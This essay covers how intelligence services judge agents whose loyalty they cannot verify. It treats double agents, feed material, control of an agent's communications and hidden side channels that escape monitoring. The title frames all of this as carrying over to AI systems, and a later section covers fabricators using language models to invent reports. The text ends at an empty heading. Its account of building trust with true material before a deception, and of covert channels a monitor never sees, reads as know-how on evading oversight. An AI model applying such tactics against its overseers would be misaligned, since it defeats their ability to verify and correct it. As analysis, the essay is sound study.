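# How intelligence services run agents whose loyalty they cannot verify, and what carries over to AI systems

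## What an agent is and why loyalty is hard to verify

Espionage is the secret collection of information that a government or another organisation keeps from outsiders. Most states have an intelligence service, which collects such information, usually abroad, and a security service, which looks for foreign spies at home. Both are called "services" for short. They get much of their information from satellites and intercepted messages, but some of it can only come from a person who sits in the meeting or has the key to the safe.

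The staff of a service rarely have that kind of access. A staff member called the case officer looks for somebody who does, persuades him to cooperate in secret and then directs his work. The person who cooperates is the agent. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014) collects the definitions used by American counterintelligence staff, whose job is to detect and frustrate other services. In several of them, an agent is someone who acts under a service's direction but is not its officer or employee. The FBI's "special agents" are its employees, so they are not agents in this sense.

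A case officer knows his agent through meetings, messages and reports, which may be few. Contact is even more limited in a denied area, a country where the opposing service watches so closely that normal meetings are nearly impossible. Alexander Orleans, in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), puts the longest practicable meeting in Moscow in the 1980s at about four to seven minutes. The service has to use this limited contact to establish the agent's bona fides, the evidence that his identity and allegiance are what he claims. Asset validation continues this work for as long as the case runs, testing whether the agent is genuine, has the access he claims and is free of hostile control.

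### Double agents, dangles, fabricators and moles

Suppose a naval engineer works at a shipyard where his country is building a new submarine. A case officer from another country's intelligence service meets him at a trade fair, and the engineer agrees to photograph drawings for money. As long as his own country's service (the home service) doesn't know about this, he is a genuine agent of the service that recruited him.

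In the second year the home service catches him with the camera. Its officers tell him he can either go to prison or keep meeting the case officer and hand over drawings that they have picked. If he accepts, he becomes a double agent. He works with both services and hides from the recruiting service what it most needs to know, which is that the home service now controls him.

The case can also start with the home service, which chooses the engineer before any foreigner has heard of him, coaches him, and sends him to the trade fair to complain about his salary near the right person. He is then a dangle, someone one service sends out for another to recruit. Once recruited, he is also a double agent, since "dangle" describes only how the case began. The dangle and the engineer with the camera pose the same problem for the recruiting service. Both are "controlled agents", meaning that the opposing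 service directs what they report and how they behave.

Suppose instead that the shipyard dismissed the engineer a month before the fair and he has told nobody. He assembles plausible drawings from trade journals and sells them. He is a fabricator, someone who invents reports for his own gain. His reports may do as much damage as a controlled agent's, but they are not part of an opposing service's plan.

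The engineer may also be honest with the recruiting service and still die because someone else betrays him. If an officer at that service's headquarters is a mole, secretly working for the home service, and reads the engineer's file, the home service will soon have his name. A mole is on the staff of the service he betrays, while a double agent deals with it from outside. People often call Aldrich Ames a double agent, but he was a mole, a CIA officer who sold the identities of more than a dozen agents to the KGB in 1985. William Johnson, a former CIA officer whom Reagan quotes, thought "double agent" was misused "by amateurs and greenhorns" more than any other term.

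A "walk-in" is someone who offers to work for an intelligence service that has not approached him. The term does not indicate loyalty, because both genuine volunteers and dangles arrive this way.

### Begoum's definition of the double agent

*Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 article by F. M. Begoum, is the most careful account of these distinctions on the public record. It also contains screening questions for candidates and twenty rules for handling them. The CIA classified the article as secret and released it in 1994. Begoum was a pen name, and Reagan identifies the writer as John P. Dimmer of the CIA.

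Begoum defined a double agent as someone who does clandestine work for two services, gives at least one of them information about the other, and knowingly withholds significant facts from one on the other's instructions. The definition also allows for an unwitting double agent, whom one service manipulates so skilfully that he withholds such facts without realising it, but Begoum considered these people extremely rare. Peddlers and fabricators are excluded because they work for themselves and so are not agents.

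Other definitions of a double agent use different criteria. The US military's joint doctrine, which Reagan prints first, requires contact with two opposing services, only one of which knows about the double contact. That excludes real cases in which a service discovers that the other side has turned its agent but keeps meeting him. Another definition in the same collection describes a person who is loyal to one side while betraying the other, so it depends on loyalty, which is the hardest thing to find out. Begoum's definition depends on what the agent withholds and on whose orders. An investigator can sometimes establish that from messages, documents or a confession without determining which side the agent prefers.

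Even an agent who admits to working for another service may be hiding who ultimately directs him. Begoum describes volunteers who truthfully admitted to working for the military service of a Soviet satellite state but concealed that the KGB was directing them. The KGB kept this from the satellite service too. Such an agent is also likely to have side communications, a channel to his real directors that he hides from his new case officer, such as a second system of secret writing.

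### Why true reports do not settle the question

The recruiting service might compare some of the engineer's drawings with satellite photographs and find that every one is accurate. This would clear him only if his home service never released true drawings, but services do release true information through controlled agents to make them credible. This information is usually called feed material, and the FBI's definition, which Reagan reproduces, describes it as usually true but unimportant. A true report therefore counts in an agent's favour only to the extent that the opposing service would have refused to release it. A well-run controlled agent can send the same reports as a genuine one, as long as they contain only what the opposing service is willing to release.

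The recruiting service has to estimate how much real information the opposing service would give up to establish a double agent, and that amount varies. Begoum wrote in 1962 that the Soviet services would sacrifice valuable information to establish an important double agent. According to Orleans, the KGB had become reluctant to do so by the 1980s. Its officers feared that a superior might later judge the material too sensitive and punish whoever had released it, and that a dangle with something valuable to offer might take the reward and really change sides. A Western officer who knew about this reluctance could reasonably treat a valuable report as some evidence that the agent was genuine, but would be misled if the KGB made an exception.

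Very sensitive information is good evidence that a source is genuine, but it is not proof. Begoum considers a stranger who says he belongs to another service and reveals something his superiors would surely never give away just to have him believed. Even then, Begoum writes, the man could be either telling the truth or acting as a provocation, though his manner will sometimes suggest which.

A good record is also limited evidence that the next report is true. A service that plans to deceive often starts by passing what Begoum calls build-up material, so that the later false report is more readily believed. One would expect two years of accurate drawings both from a genuine engineer and from a home service preparing to pass a single false figure for the submarine's diving depth.

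Services rely on independent checks where they can. But they recruit agents to get information they cannot get otherwise, so the reports that matter most tend to be the ones nobody can check. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, called validation very difficult in denied areas because there may be few or no other sources to compare with the agent's reports.

### The two errors

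A service that cannot verify its agents' loyalty will sometimes trust an agent controlled by an adversary and sometimes reject a genuine one.

Trusting an agent whom the other side controls largely harms people who have never heard his name. Ministers and commanders act on his reports. By running the case, the case officer reveals how his service communicates, trains and pays, and who some of its staff are. The service spends time on a case that yields nothing, and may expose other agents. Ehrman, a retired CIA analyst, wrote in 2009 that double agents and dangles usually return too little to justify the effort of running them. He withdrew that judgment in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?* (2024). After studying more cases, many with the CIA as the victim, he concluded that a well-run operation of this kind "can be devastating to the target service".

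When a service turns away a genuine agent, he has already taken the risk of making contact, and he must take it again if he tries again. The service loses what he knew and seldom finds out what that was. This makes rejecting a genuine agent much harder to recognize as a mistake than accepting a controlled one. A controlled agent may eventually be exposed by a defector's account or a promise he fails to keep, but a rejected volunteer leaves only a thin file with a negative judgment in it.

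The CIA made both errors on a large scale, one after the other. From the early 1960s until 1974, its chief of counterintelligence, James Angleton, assumed that nearly all Soviet volunteers and defectors were probably provocations. Redmond concluded that this paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc. In 1971 a CIA case officer, Burton Gerber, reviewed the sources Angleton had condemned and found that most had probably been genuine, and Orleans accepts this finding. After Angleton left, officers went to the other extreme and refused to believe that their own agents could be fabricators or under hostile control, and controlled cases flourished. Redmond added that officers were particularly unwilling to believe it when promotions were involved.

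That remark about promotions points to a bias that is not specific to Angleton or his critics. A productive agent helps a case officer's career, while the harm from a false one comes later and falls mostly on others. An officer whose job is to find hostile agents has the opposite incentive, because it is hard to show which of the people he condemned were honest.

The two errors do not always offset each other, because trusting a false agent can lead a service to reject a true one. In 1989, according to Orleans, the CIA discarded reporting from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, as possibly under KGB control. It apparently did so because of information from another source, whom it was inclined to believe but whom the KGB controlled.

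### Control is a matter of degree, and is not loyalty

Begoum defines control as a case officer's ability, with his service behind him, to start, change or stop what an agent does because he has physical or psychological leverage over the agent. The officer does not have to use the leverage, since letting the agent see that it exists can be enough. Orleans still used this definition in 2025.

Begoum warned that control over an agent is a matter of degree. A case officer abroad usually has no power to arrest anyone, so he cannot handle an agent as a policeman handles an informer. If he presses too bluntly, the agent may confess to the other side to escape an unbearable position. Complete physical control is rare except in wartime, when a service can hold a captured agent in custody. In peacetime, a service may have partial control over an agent who lives where it can watch him constantly,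 or who lives elsewhere but works inside a guarded installation. The more control a service has over the agent himself, the more it tends to have over his messages. The opposing service always has some control over a double agent too, because he must carry out at least some of the tasks it sets him.

Nothing in the definition refers to what the agent wants. After his arrest, the engineer photographs what the home service tells him to, though he may detest its officers. Begoum thought that an agent who agrees to be doubled under duress is unlikely to really change his loyalty, unless he had served the other side unwillingly and is relieved to be found out. He wrote that many of the others gradually start changing their attitude each time they cross the border. The service can lose control of such an agent at a bad moment. Even an agent whose captors handle every message may manage to warn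 his own service that he has been caught by including a duress signal, a prearranged sign (sometimes the absence of an expected one). A number of captured Soviet, British and German agents did this during the Second World War.

An agent can also be loyal without being under the service's control. If the engineer had volunteered because he hated his government, the recruiting service would have had a devoted agent but little means of directing him beyond asking for particular drawings and waiting. If he were then arrested, his sympathies would not change, but his own country's service would control his reports. So even a service that was certain of an agent's loyalty would also need to know who else could dictate his next message before deciding whether to believe it.

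### The services and the public record

A handful of services recur in the documented cases:

- The CIA is the main American service for intelligence abroad.
- The FBI is the American federal police force, and also hunts foreign spies inside the United States.
- The KGB's First Chief Directorate collected intelligence abroad for the Soviet Union.
- The KGB's Second Chief Directorate handled counterintelligence at home, which included watching CIA officers in Moscow.
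- MI5 is the British security service.
- The Abwehr was the intelligence service of the German armed forces until 1944.
- SOE, the Special Operations Executive, was a British wartime organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe for sabotage and to support resistance groups.

Outsiders have learned much more about these services since the mid-1990s, though their knowledge is still uneven. Ehrman credits the release of the Venona documents (Soviet intelligence messages that American codebreakers had read), the opening of Cold War archives, the material the Soviet defector Vasiliy Mitrokhin brought out, memoirs, and authorised and unauthorised disclosures. Orleans built his account of a major Soviet deception entirely from public material. To his knowledge, the primary documents remain classified, and where public versions contradicted each other, he followed the better-supported one.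 Memoirs have the further weakness that their writers took part in the disputes they describe, and their reputations often depended on whether a particular agent was genuine.

The public record is also selective, and further declassification may not fix this. Cases become public when an agent confesses, a defector talks or an archive opens. The record does not identify controlled agents whom nobody suspected, or genuine volunteers who were wrongly distrusted and whose files nobody reopened. Known cases can show how services make each error, but they cannot provide a reliable estimate of how often.

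## Recruiting an agent and assessing a volunteer

Intelligence services pick out and cultivate some agents, while others volunteer. A service can study someone it has picked before asking him for anything secret, but it may have to decide whether to accept a volunteer based on a single note.

### The recruitment cycle

CIA case officers learn a standard sequence called the agent recruitment cycle. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article on how the CIA trains its recruiters, divides it into six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either passing the agent to another officer or ending the relationship. Burkett presents the cycle as a way to get information, not as a test of loyalty. An officer who follows it still gathers evidence about the person, but he learns about their access to information early and their loyalty late, if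 at all.

Spotting starts from what analysts or policymakers want to know. If they want the diving depth of a new submarine, the officer looks for people who work on the hull and finds the shipyard engineer. At this stage he knows the engineer's job but nothing about his allegiance. Even someone the officer chose himself may already work for a hostile service, through a tactic Begoum describes called the "stake-out". The hostile service works out which of a country's citizens its opponent would most want to recruit, recruits them first and waits for the opponent to approach them. Begoum thought this worked better in Africa than in Europe, where recruiters had probably already approached most people with valuable access.

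In the assessing step, the officer finds out whether the engineer has access to the drawings and begins to judge his motives, weaknesses and suitability. This can expose a fabricator, such as an engineer the shipyard has already dismissed. It does little to expose a dangle, whose job and access may both be real.

Developing means building a relationship and trying out small requests. Burkett's example is the internal telephone directory, a classic first item because it is not public but hardly secret. If the engineer hands it over, he has broken a rule for the officer, unless his home service gave him permission. That service would lose almost nothing by letting the directory go, so the officer has learned that the engineer is willing, but not much about whom he serves.

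In recruiting, the officer openly asks the engineer to work in secret. This exposes the officer, because the engineer can report him. Begoum warned that "it is not possible to un-recruit a man", which is a reason to check the engineer beforehand. Agreement is weak evidence of loyalty, because a dangle (a false volunteer sent by the opposing service) would also agree.

Only in handling does the officer see how the agent behaves under instruction over months or years. Burkett lists several signs of influence over an agent, which he says officers sometimes mislabel as control:

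- He says who his own sources are.
- He does not put subjects off limits.
- He admits when he doesn't know something, and takes reasonable risks to find out.
- He knowingly hands over material that would get him into trouble.
- He follows instructions on how to collect information and travel to meetings.

These signs help somewhat in detecting a fabricator, who would rather not name sources or admit ignorance, but they are less useful against a controlled agent. The service controlling him can tell him to be open and obedient, and he is in no danger when he hands over material that would send a genuine agent to prison, because that service selected it.

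A new case officer has less invested in an agent's success than the officer who recruited the agent, and may notice what his predecessor missed. Begoum similarly advised a service that inherits a double agent from another service to find out for itself how the case really began.

### MICE and RASCLS

Case officers usually use the acronym MICE to explain why people spy. It stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. During the Second World War, the CIA's predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, told its recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. Burkett writes that this rule lost much of its force in the Cold War, and that money is now the motive officers think of first.

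MICE implies that an agent will last as long as his motive does. A paid agent stays while the money comes and nobody offers more, and an ideological agent stays while he believes, which may be a long time. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary from the Cubans. Coerced agents are the least dependable. Burkett says they are often resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment, and that CIA training discourages coercion. Ego often takes the form of a grievance, as with an officer passed over for promotion. Burkett accepts that a grievance can lead someone to start spying but doubts that it can keep him spying for decades.

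Burkett mainly objects that MICE leads officers to focus on an agent's weaknesses. An officer who decides that his agent works for money may treat a committed man as hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer of the early Cold War, who often saw American colleagues cut off an agent's funds to discipline him. Felix thought this reduced the agent to a pensioner and often made his information highly unreliable.

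Burkett would rather train officers in six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in the 1980s. Their initials make RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should repay a favour, even a small one such as help with a visa.
- Authority: they tend to comply with someone who appears to have standing and a powerful organisation behind him.
- Scarcity: an offer looks better if it may soon disappear.
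- Commitment and consistency: having agreed to something small, people agree more easily to the next step, because they want to appear consistent.
- Liking: they do more for someone who resembles them and seems to understand them.
- Social proof: they are reassured to hear that others have done the same.

If this account is right, reliability depends on the relationship and can grow with time. Someone who has sacrificed a great deal will try hard to keep believing the sacrifice was right. Burkett thinks this helps explain why Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, continued after it was clear that the authorities were closing in. Clumsy handling or a badly managed change of case officer would then threaten the agent's reliability.

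But the other side can use the same techniques. When Aldrich Ames went to the Soviet embassy in 1985, he meant to make one sale for $50,000. The KGB officer Victor Cherkashin told him that Ames's safety was the KGB's only real concern, and that it could protect him only if it knew who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's agents in the Soviet Union. If the home service catches the engineer, one of its officers can become his confidant in the same way, so an agent who is attached to one case officer can still be won over by another.

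The evidence for RASCLS is also weaker than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's experiments, as Burkett describes them, tested whether people agree to a modest request after hearing a larger one, which is very different from spying for ten years. Burkett connects the two by using the six principles to explain famous cases after the fact, and one could do much the same with MICE.

### What studies of known spies found

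PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, has studied known American spies since the 1980s. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people, most of them convicted, and groups them by when they began spying. Money was a motive for 41 percent of those who started before 1980, 45 percent of those who started in the 1980s, and 28 percent of those who started from 1990 on. It was still the most common motive in the latest group, ahead of divided loyalties at 22 percent, but 68 percent of that group received no payment.

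These percentages are uncertain. Burkett takes his from an earlier report in the same series and gives 47 percent for the early Cold War and 74 percent for the 1980s. Researchers had to infer motives largely from press reports and other open sources. The data leave out undetected spies, and knowing why people started spying doesn't show which of them would have remained reliable. Still, the figures suggest that an officer who looks only for people who need money will miss many possible agents.

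Sixty percent of the latest group volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of the rest, or about a quarter of the whole group, and family or friends recruited the other 40 percent. Volunteers may be easier to catch, which would make them overrepresented in the sample. Even so, a service that refused volunteers would lose a major source of agents.

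### How double agents begin

Begoum sorted double agents into three groups by how their cases started, because he thought a case's origin affects the operation for as long as it lasts.

A walk-in or talk-in is someone who says he works for a hostile service and offers to turn against it, which is narrower than the usual sense of "walk-in". He may come in person, write, telephone or send somebody. Begoum wrote that some of these people had proved reliable and very valuable.

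Like the engineer caught with his camera, an agent who is detected and doubled agrees under an open or implied threat. Begoum also put "redoubled" agents in this group, whose original service discovers the doubling and persuades them to reverse again. He thought most operations with such people were a waste of time and little more than "unauthorized liaison with the enemy".

A provocation agent works for the opposing service throughout. An active one approaches the target service and claims to want to change sides, while a passive one waits for it to find him, as in the stake-out.

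At first contact, an active provocation agent tells the same story as a genuine walk-in, so the officer can't tell from the story alone which one he has met. Begoum considered the agent's original affiliation the best clue to how he would behave: which service he first worked for, whether he joined willingly, how long he stayed and how deeply he was involved. An agent with many years of experience may also have seen two services from the inside, and may know more about clandestine work than the officer assessing him.

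### Begoum's four screening questions

Begoum wanted an officer to make four judgments before taking on a double agent.

One or two sessions with a volunteer normally produce enough information to check whether he has told everything, using a polygraph test (which records bodily reactions during questioning), a search of the files and a check on any leads. The most dangerous things he could be hiding are earlier work for an intelligence service and side communications with others.

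Begoum called a candidate's ability to last "stayability". It requires continued access to the opposing service and the stamina to bear the pressure of a double role. A candidate who lacks either may still be useful for a short operation.

*Does the adversary trust him?* An officer can look at the quality of the communications equipment the other service has issued him, the rank of his case officer, his training and the importance of what he is asked for. If the other service shows little trust in him, there is little to gain by doubling him. But these signs are better evidence of his value than of his honesty, because if he is a provocation, his service can supply a senior case officer and a good radio to make him look trusted.

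*Can the service control his communications both ways?* It has to control his messages both to itself and to the adversary. Begoum thought the adversary's channels were hard to control even in the best circumstances, and that controlling them took a great deal of time, skill and usually manpower.

Begoum did not rule a candidate out for one or even two negative answers, but he wanted unusually strong advantages to offset them. He also accepted that the temperament suited to the work is unattractive. Perhaps a majority of willing double agents, he wrote, have much in common with confidence tricksters. They are calm under stress, bored by routine, exploitative, and fond of deception for its own sake. They are reliable as long as their instructions match what they take to be their own interests. A man with these traits is as well equipped to fool his own case officer as the opposing one.

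These questions suit someone who admits a connection with the other side. A volunteer who claims none gives the officer even less to examine, especially in a denied area, where an hour of relaxed questioning may be impossible.

### Adolf Tolkachev, 1977 to 1985

Adolf Tolkachev designed radar systems at a research institute in Moscow. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on the CIA's classified files to describe how he tried to reach the Americans. The first man he approached happened to be the head of the CIA's staff in the city.

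| Date | Tolkachev's approach | The CIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | Handed over a note at a petrol station proposing a meeting | Headquarters refused. He had given no name and no sign of access, and it wanted to protect planned operations and a coming visit by the new Secretary of State |
| 3 February 1977 | Dropped a second note into the chief's car | No reply, under the same decision |
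| Mid-February 1977 | Wrote that he was an engineer and understood the fear of provocation | The chief asked to respond. Headquarters forbade it on counterintelligence grounds |
| May 1977 | Banged on the chief's car | The chief ignored him |
| December 1977 | Sent two typed pages on aircraft electronics through a man he met in a market | Headquarters refused again in early January 1978 |
| 16 February 1978 | Gave more intelligence and most of his telephone number | Headquarters agreed to contact. Two calls reached only his wife |
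| 1 March 1978 | Handed over 11 pages with his name, address and employer | A case officer reached him by telephone on 5 March |

Headquarters refused in January 1978 partly because it did not want to lose a case officer to a dangle. The Soviet government had expelled an American official a week earlier, and the CIA had withdrawn two case officers from Moscow the year before, after their cases were compromised. Headquarters' evaluators also judged that Tolkachev's two pages were interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union.

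A test of this kind guards against feed material, but Tolkachev couldn't easily meet it. In his note of 16 February 1978, he pointed out that he was afraid to identify himself in a letter that might fall into the wrong hands, and that the CIA was afraid to meet him until he did. He gave the last two digits of his telephone number by standing in a bus queue holding two pieces of plywood, with a number on each, while the new CIA chief's wife drove past.

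Chance also helped him, because that same month the Pentagon told the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, which he had offered in December. This made him more worth the risk, but it was not evidence that he was genuine.

Even then, the CIA corresponded with Tolkachev before arranging a meeting. In August it left him materials for secret writing, hidden in a workman's dirty mitten near a telephone box. In September it received three letters from him with useful intelligence on Soviet radar, which finally persuaded senior managers that he was genuine. A case officer, John Guilsher, met him on 1 January 1979, about two years after his first note, and Tolkachev handed over 91 pages. The letters had let the CIA gather evidence about him without exposing an officer to a possible dangle, though it had to reveal some of its methods to get them.

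A senior American military recipient of Tolkachev's information wrote in March 1979 that all of it agreed with existing photographs and intercepts, and that the Soviets would consider the new material quite damaging. Over the next several years Tolkachev delivered hundreds of rolls of film. According to a Defense Department memorandum, the US Air Force completely changed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its latest fighters because of him. American specialists were still working through his material around 1990. The Soviets had arrested him in 1985 and executed him the following year. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer, had almost certainly betrayed him, and Ames had also given the KGB his name.

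His motives do not fit neatly under one letter of MICE. He called himself a dissident at heart and spoke of the brutal treatment of his wife's parents under Stalin. He also bargained hard over money and got an annual salary that started at the level of the US president's, although he said he wanted it mainly as proof that the CIA valued his work. He had decided to cooperate years before he met a skilled recruiter, so a recruiter's skill does not explain his decision. Influence may have helped keep him cooperating afterwards, but he often pressed for more meetings and better cameras while the CIA urged caution.

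Headquarters' decision to turn Tolkachev away in January 1977 was reasonable. It had only one anonymous note, and the KGB regularly sent dangles (fake volunteers) to expose CIA officers, as it would again with Zhomov in 1987. Headquarters also gave specific reasons for refusing and changed its mind when the evidence improved, unlike in the Angleton years, when suspicion was indiscriminate. But the case shows that even a reasonable refusal can lose a service a valuable agent. Tolkachev tried seven times, and wrote in his last note that he would give up if it failed. A less persistent volunteer would have stopped sooner and remained unidentified in the CIA's files.

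### Language models and first contact

Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that artificial intelligence will make volunteers harder to assess. Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, says his article is about what services ought to do and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

A fabricator used to need a good memory and a gift for storytelling. Mulligan points out that a fabricator could now give a language model his past reports, the names of his colleagues, the structure of his office, and details of his case officer's personality and usual questions, then ask it for plausible new reports. If he ran the model on his own computer, a security service would be less likely to notice. Someone with a suitable job title but no real access could build a career as an agent this way. Mulligan thinks agents may already be doing this, but gives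 no documented case.

He also argues that, until recently, a false source who could produce convincing forged photographs or documents had an intelligence service behind him, so an officer who discovered such a forgery had reason to suspect a controlled agent. If anybody can now make them, an officer can no longer tell so easily whether he is dealing with an opposing service or with one man who wants money.

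Mulligan also proposes having an AI system handle first contact with walk-ins. He writes that most walk-ins are unhelpful, including deranged people, fabricators and dangles, but some of the best agents began as walk-ins, so services keep exposing their officers to all of them. An AI system could question visitors first, and staff with no intelligence role could turn away the obvious problem cases. He expects that better systems may eventually recognise dangles too. He reports no trial of the proposal.

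Its most plausible benefit is that a service could answer more people without revealing an officer to them. A system that screened volunteers by what they first offered would have turned Tolkachev away, as headquarters did, because his early notes contained no intelligence. One that kept in contact with him through a safe channel might have identified him much sooner. But he left his name out of his early notes because he worried about who might handle them, and he might not have trusted a machine with it either. A hostile service could also send several people to the same system, compare how it treated them, and use what it learned to prepare its next dangle.

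## Controlling an agent and his communications

A service can control an agent it has accepted through his messages, pay and assignments, through his tie to the case officer, and in rare cases by locking him up. These methods are easiest to study in a double agent, because two services are using them on the same man.

The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960) was based on two years of research into the agency's own double-agent cases. Begoum's 1962 article uses the same definition and the same four screening questions, often in the same words. Both documents therefore record one service's experience, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

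Suppose the KGB sends a translator to West Germany to report on Soviet émigrés. He goes to the CIA, admits this, and offers to continue his KGB work under American direction. The CIA has to find out how much of his behaviour it can control.

### The means of control

Begoum wrote that a service must control at least part of an agent's communications, because controlling his messages means controlling much of what he can do. The strictest method is for the case officer to sit beside the translator whenever he uses his radio. The CIA guide described this as seldom feasible and recommended monitoring everything the agent sent and received, with or without his knowledge. If he uses couriers or dead drops (hiding places where one person leaves a package for another), someone has to watch those too.

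Monitoring also provides an early check on the translator's story. Most agents who took instructions from hostile voice broadcasts were scheduled to receive one at least weekly, so the CIA could listen for the next one. If it came when he said it would, that part of his story was probably true. But the KGB would also broadcast to a man it had sent to deceive the CIA.

The weakness of this kind of control is that the KGB designed the channel. It chose the codes and the timetable, and it can call the translator to a meeting in East Berlin where no American can listen.

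A service can also use money to control an agent. The CIA guide told case officers to treat pay this way, and Begoum suggested a form of escrow. The translator hands over what the KGB pays him, the CIA puts it in a bank in a third country, and he gets the whole sum when the operation ends successfully. This gives him a reason to keep going and to avoid being caught.

But escrow works badly for some agents. According to the guide, willing double agents wanted quick rewards and lost interest in distant ones. In the cases it covered, they outnumbered unwilling ones seven to one. The other service can pay the agent in cash right away, or pay his relatives. It can also use money as a test, by ordering the translator to take a trip he can't afford. If the CIA buys the ticket, the KGB may wonder where he got the money, so the guide advised case officers to be slow to help.

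According to what case officers and their agents told the CIA's researchers, money helped motivate 77 percent of the agents to work for the CIA and 50 percent to work for the other side. Judging by the percentages, the sample could have been as small as 22 people. The answers also reflect some wishful thinking. Half the agents reportedly served the CIA partly because they enjoyed clandestine work, but only 27 percent served the opposition partly for that reason. The guide pointed out that a man who enjoys secrecy probably enjoys it whichever side he is working for.

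Assignments show whether an agent will follow instructions, and they let a service direct him to the information it wants. But the KGB is giving the translator assignments too, and the guide acknowledged that the adversary has almost all the initiative in such a case. Begoum told officers not to correct the other side's work, even when it was so careless that the local police might notice, because an agent who suddenly became better at his job or escaped trouble too easily would attract suspicion.

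The case officer also has to keep the translator away from subjects too sensitive to pass on, preferably without his noticing. If the translator has already written a report for the KGB and the CIA forbids him to send it, he may send it anyway. He also learns from the refusal which facts the Americans want to protect, and the KGB can learn that from him.

Burkett expected a good relationship with the case officer to make an agent more reliable, but the CIA guide warned that a willing double agent's feeling of closeness was likely to last about as long as the meeting. It added that even a family left behind in a hostile country often had less hold on him than it seemed to. Unwilling double agents formed real attachments and usually tried to carry out orders they had accepted, but they were unreliable over longer periods because they wanted the operation to stop and tended to make slips, deliberately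 or not, that would end it.

The opposing case officer has a relationship with the agent too. Begoum reminded American officers that a Russian double agent and his KGB handler shared a language and a culture, even if the agent hated communism. Fear tied agents to the other side less reliably. Half of the double agents in the CIA's study said they had worked for the other side at least partly out of duress or fear, and the guide said this pressure could itself drive an agent to approach a Western service. The agents had an obvious reason to claim duress, and the guide allowed that they might have exaggerated.

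Physical custody gives a service the most control over an agent. A service that holds a captured radio operator can decide when he transmits, read each message before he sends it and stop him altogether, as MI5 could with captured German agents during the Second World War. But he may still send a duress signal, and his obedience under guard does not show whether he would obey without it.

### Side communications

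Controlling an agent's known channel can mislead a service if he also has a hidden one. Suppose the translator tells the CIA about his radio but not about his secret writing. The KGB then sends him only radio messages it doesn't mind the Americans reading. The CIA monitors them all, finds nothing wrong and becomes more confident. Meanwhile, the translator uses secret writing to tell an address in Vienna what the CIA has asked him and how much he has admitted.

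The CIA guide warned that this could happen even with an agent who seemed to have been caught. The adversary might want part of its connection with him to be discovered, and his confession might omit the one channel that mattered.

A service can search for an agent's hidden channels of communication but can't prove that he has none, because it can only look where they would leave traces. Begoum's suggestions included intercepting the agent's post, tapping his telephone, following him, examining his documents and equipment, and checking the names of people with family, emotional or business ties to him. All of this takes staff, and much of it is impossible in a denied area.

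### Begoum's handling rules

Several of Begoum's twenty rules are meant to limit the damage if the agent turns out to be disloyal.

The first control is to keep testing the agent. He should take a polygraph early and again later, and his case officer should watch for changes in his motives. Even if he passes a test, the KGB may recruit, frighten or persuade him on his next trip. The CIA guide called it "manifestly insecure" to run a case as a series of conversations in which the officer writes down whatever the agent says.

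The translator should also report everything the KGB gives him, including money, gifts, equipment and documents, and hand it over where that is safe. Begoum's reason was that a man who keeps some of it "may grow confused about which side he is working for". The rule also lets technicians examine a radio or a codebook, and an undeclared gift that turns up later is a warning sign. Begoum did not want officers to apply the rule too rigidly, so he offered escrow as an alternative to confiscation.

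Begoum's advice about secrecy is harder to follow when an officer likes the agent. The officer should not reveal what his service knows about the adversary, or who its other sources are, and should work from the information the agent himself has supplied. Begoum thought junior officers were especially tempted to show off. The CIA guide told them to handle the case, as far as possible, as though the agent would repeat everything to the opposition. Secrecy also helps the service check the agent, because he can't shape his answers around facts he doesn't know it has. Begoum added that an experienced double agent would find this discretion reassuring, since it suggested the service would protect his secrets too.

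The service must record exactly what classified information it passes through him, who approved the release and when. It should also keep dated notes of every task the other side sets him. The guide recommended logging all his reports to the adversary, even those with nothing classified in them. If the KGB later turns out to know something about the CIA that is not in the log, the translator becomes a possible source of the leak. Without the log, nobody could rule out that an American officer had approved its release and forgotten. Begoum wanted officers to reread the file from time to time, because new information can change the meaning of old facts.

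Finally, Begoum told officers to decide early how the case would end. A service that stops meeting a doubtful agent leaves "an unsupervised hostile agent in place", who now knows its staff and methods. Handing him to the local security service early gives it something useful and limits what he can learn. The CIA guide, however, accepted that the ending of some long operations could not be planned at the outset. It also noted that prosecution was usually impossible, because the service had condoned the agent's work for the other side.

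### Duress signals and the two-part radio check

A duress signal is hardest for captors to detect when it is an omission, because they may notice an odd word but will not notice the absence of a sign they have never heard of. However, a tired or careless operator can leave the sign out by accident, and bad reception can make it seem missing.

SOE gave each radio operator two security checks, deliberate errors that he put into every message following a scheme known only to him and London. To give an invented example, he might change the tenth letter of every message and misspell a word near the end. The presence of these checks meant that the right person was transmitting freely.

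Having two checks meant that a prisoner could give one up. He could admit under interrogation to changing the tenth letter, and if the Germans had recorded his earlier messages, they could confirm this and might then stop looking for another check. London would see that somebody had carefully made the first error in his next message but left out the second.

If both checks were missing from a single message, the sender might be a prisoner, an impostor or a free operator who had forgotten them. The omission was stronger evidence of capture if free operators rarely forgot. Repeated omissions by a man who had used his checks before were much harder to attribute to carelessness.

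London could have acted before it was certain, by no longer sending people to his landing grounds and by asking him a personal question that a captor could not answer. It needed to avoid mentioning the checks in its messages to him, because a captor might be reading them.

MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, showed that the system could work. The Germans captured one of its Dutch radio operators, van der Reyden, early in 1942 and ordered him to transmit. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, he left out his check as agreed, and MI6 broke off contact. MI6 had also detected an earlier German attempt to use the transmitter of another captured operator, Zomer.

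### The Englandspiel, 1942 to 1944

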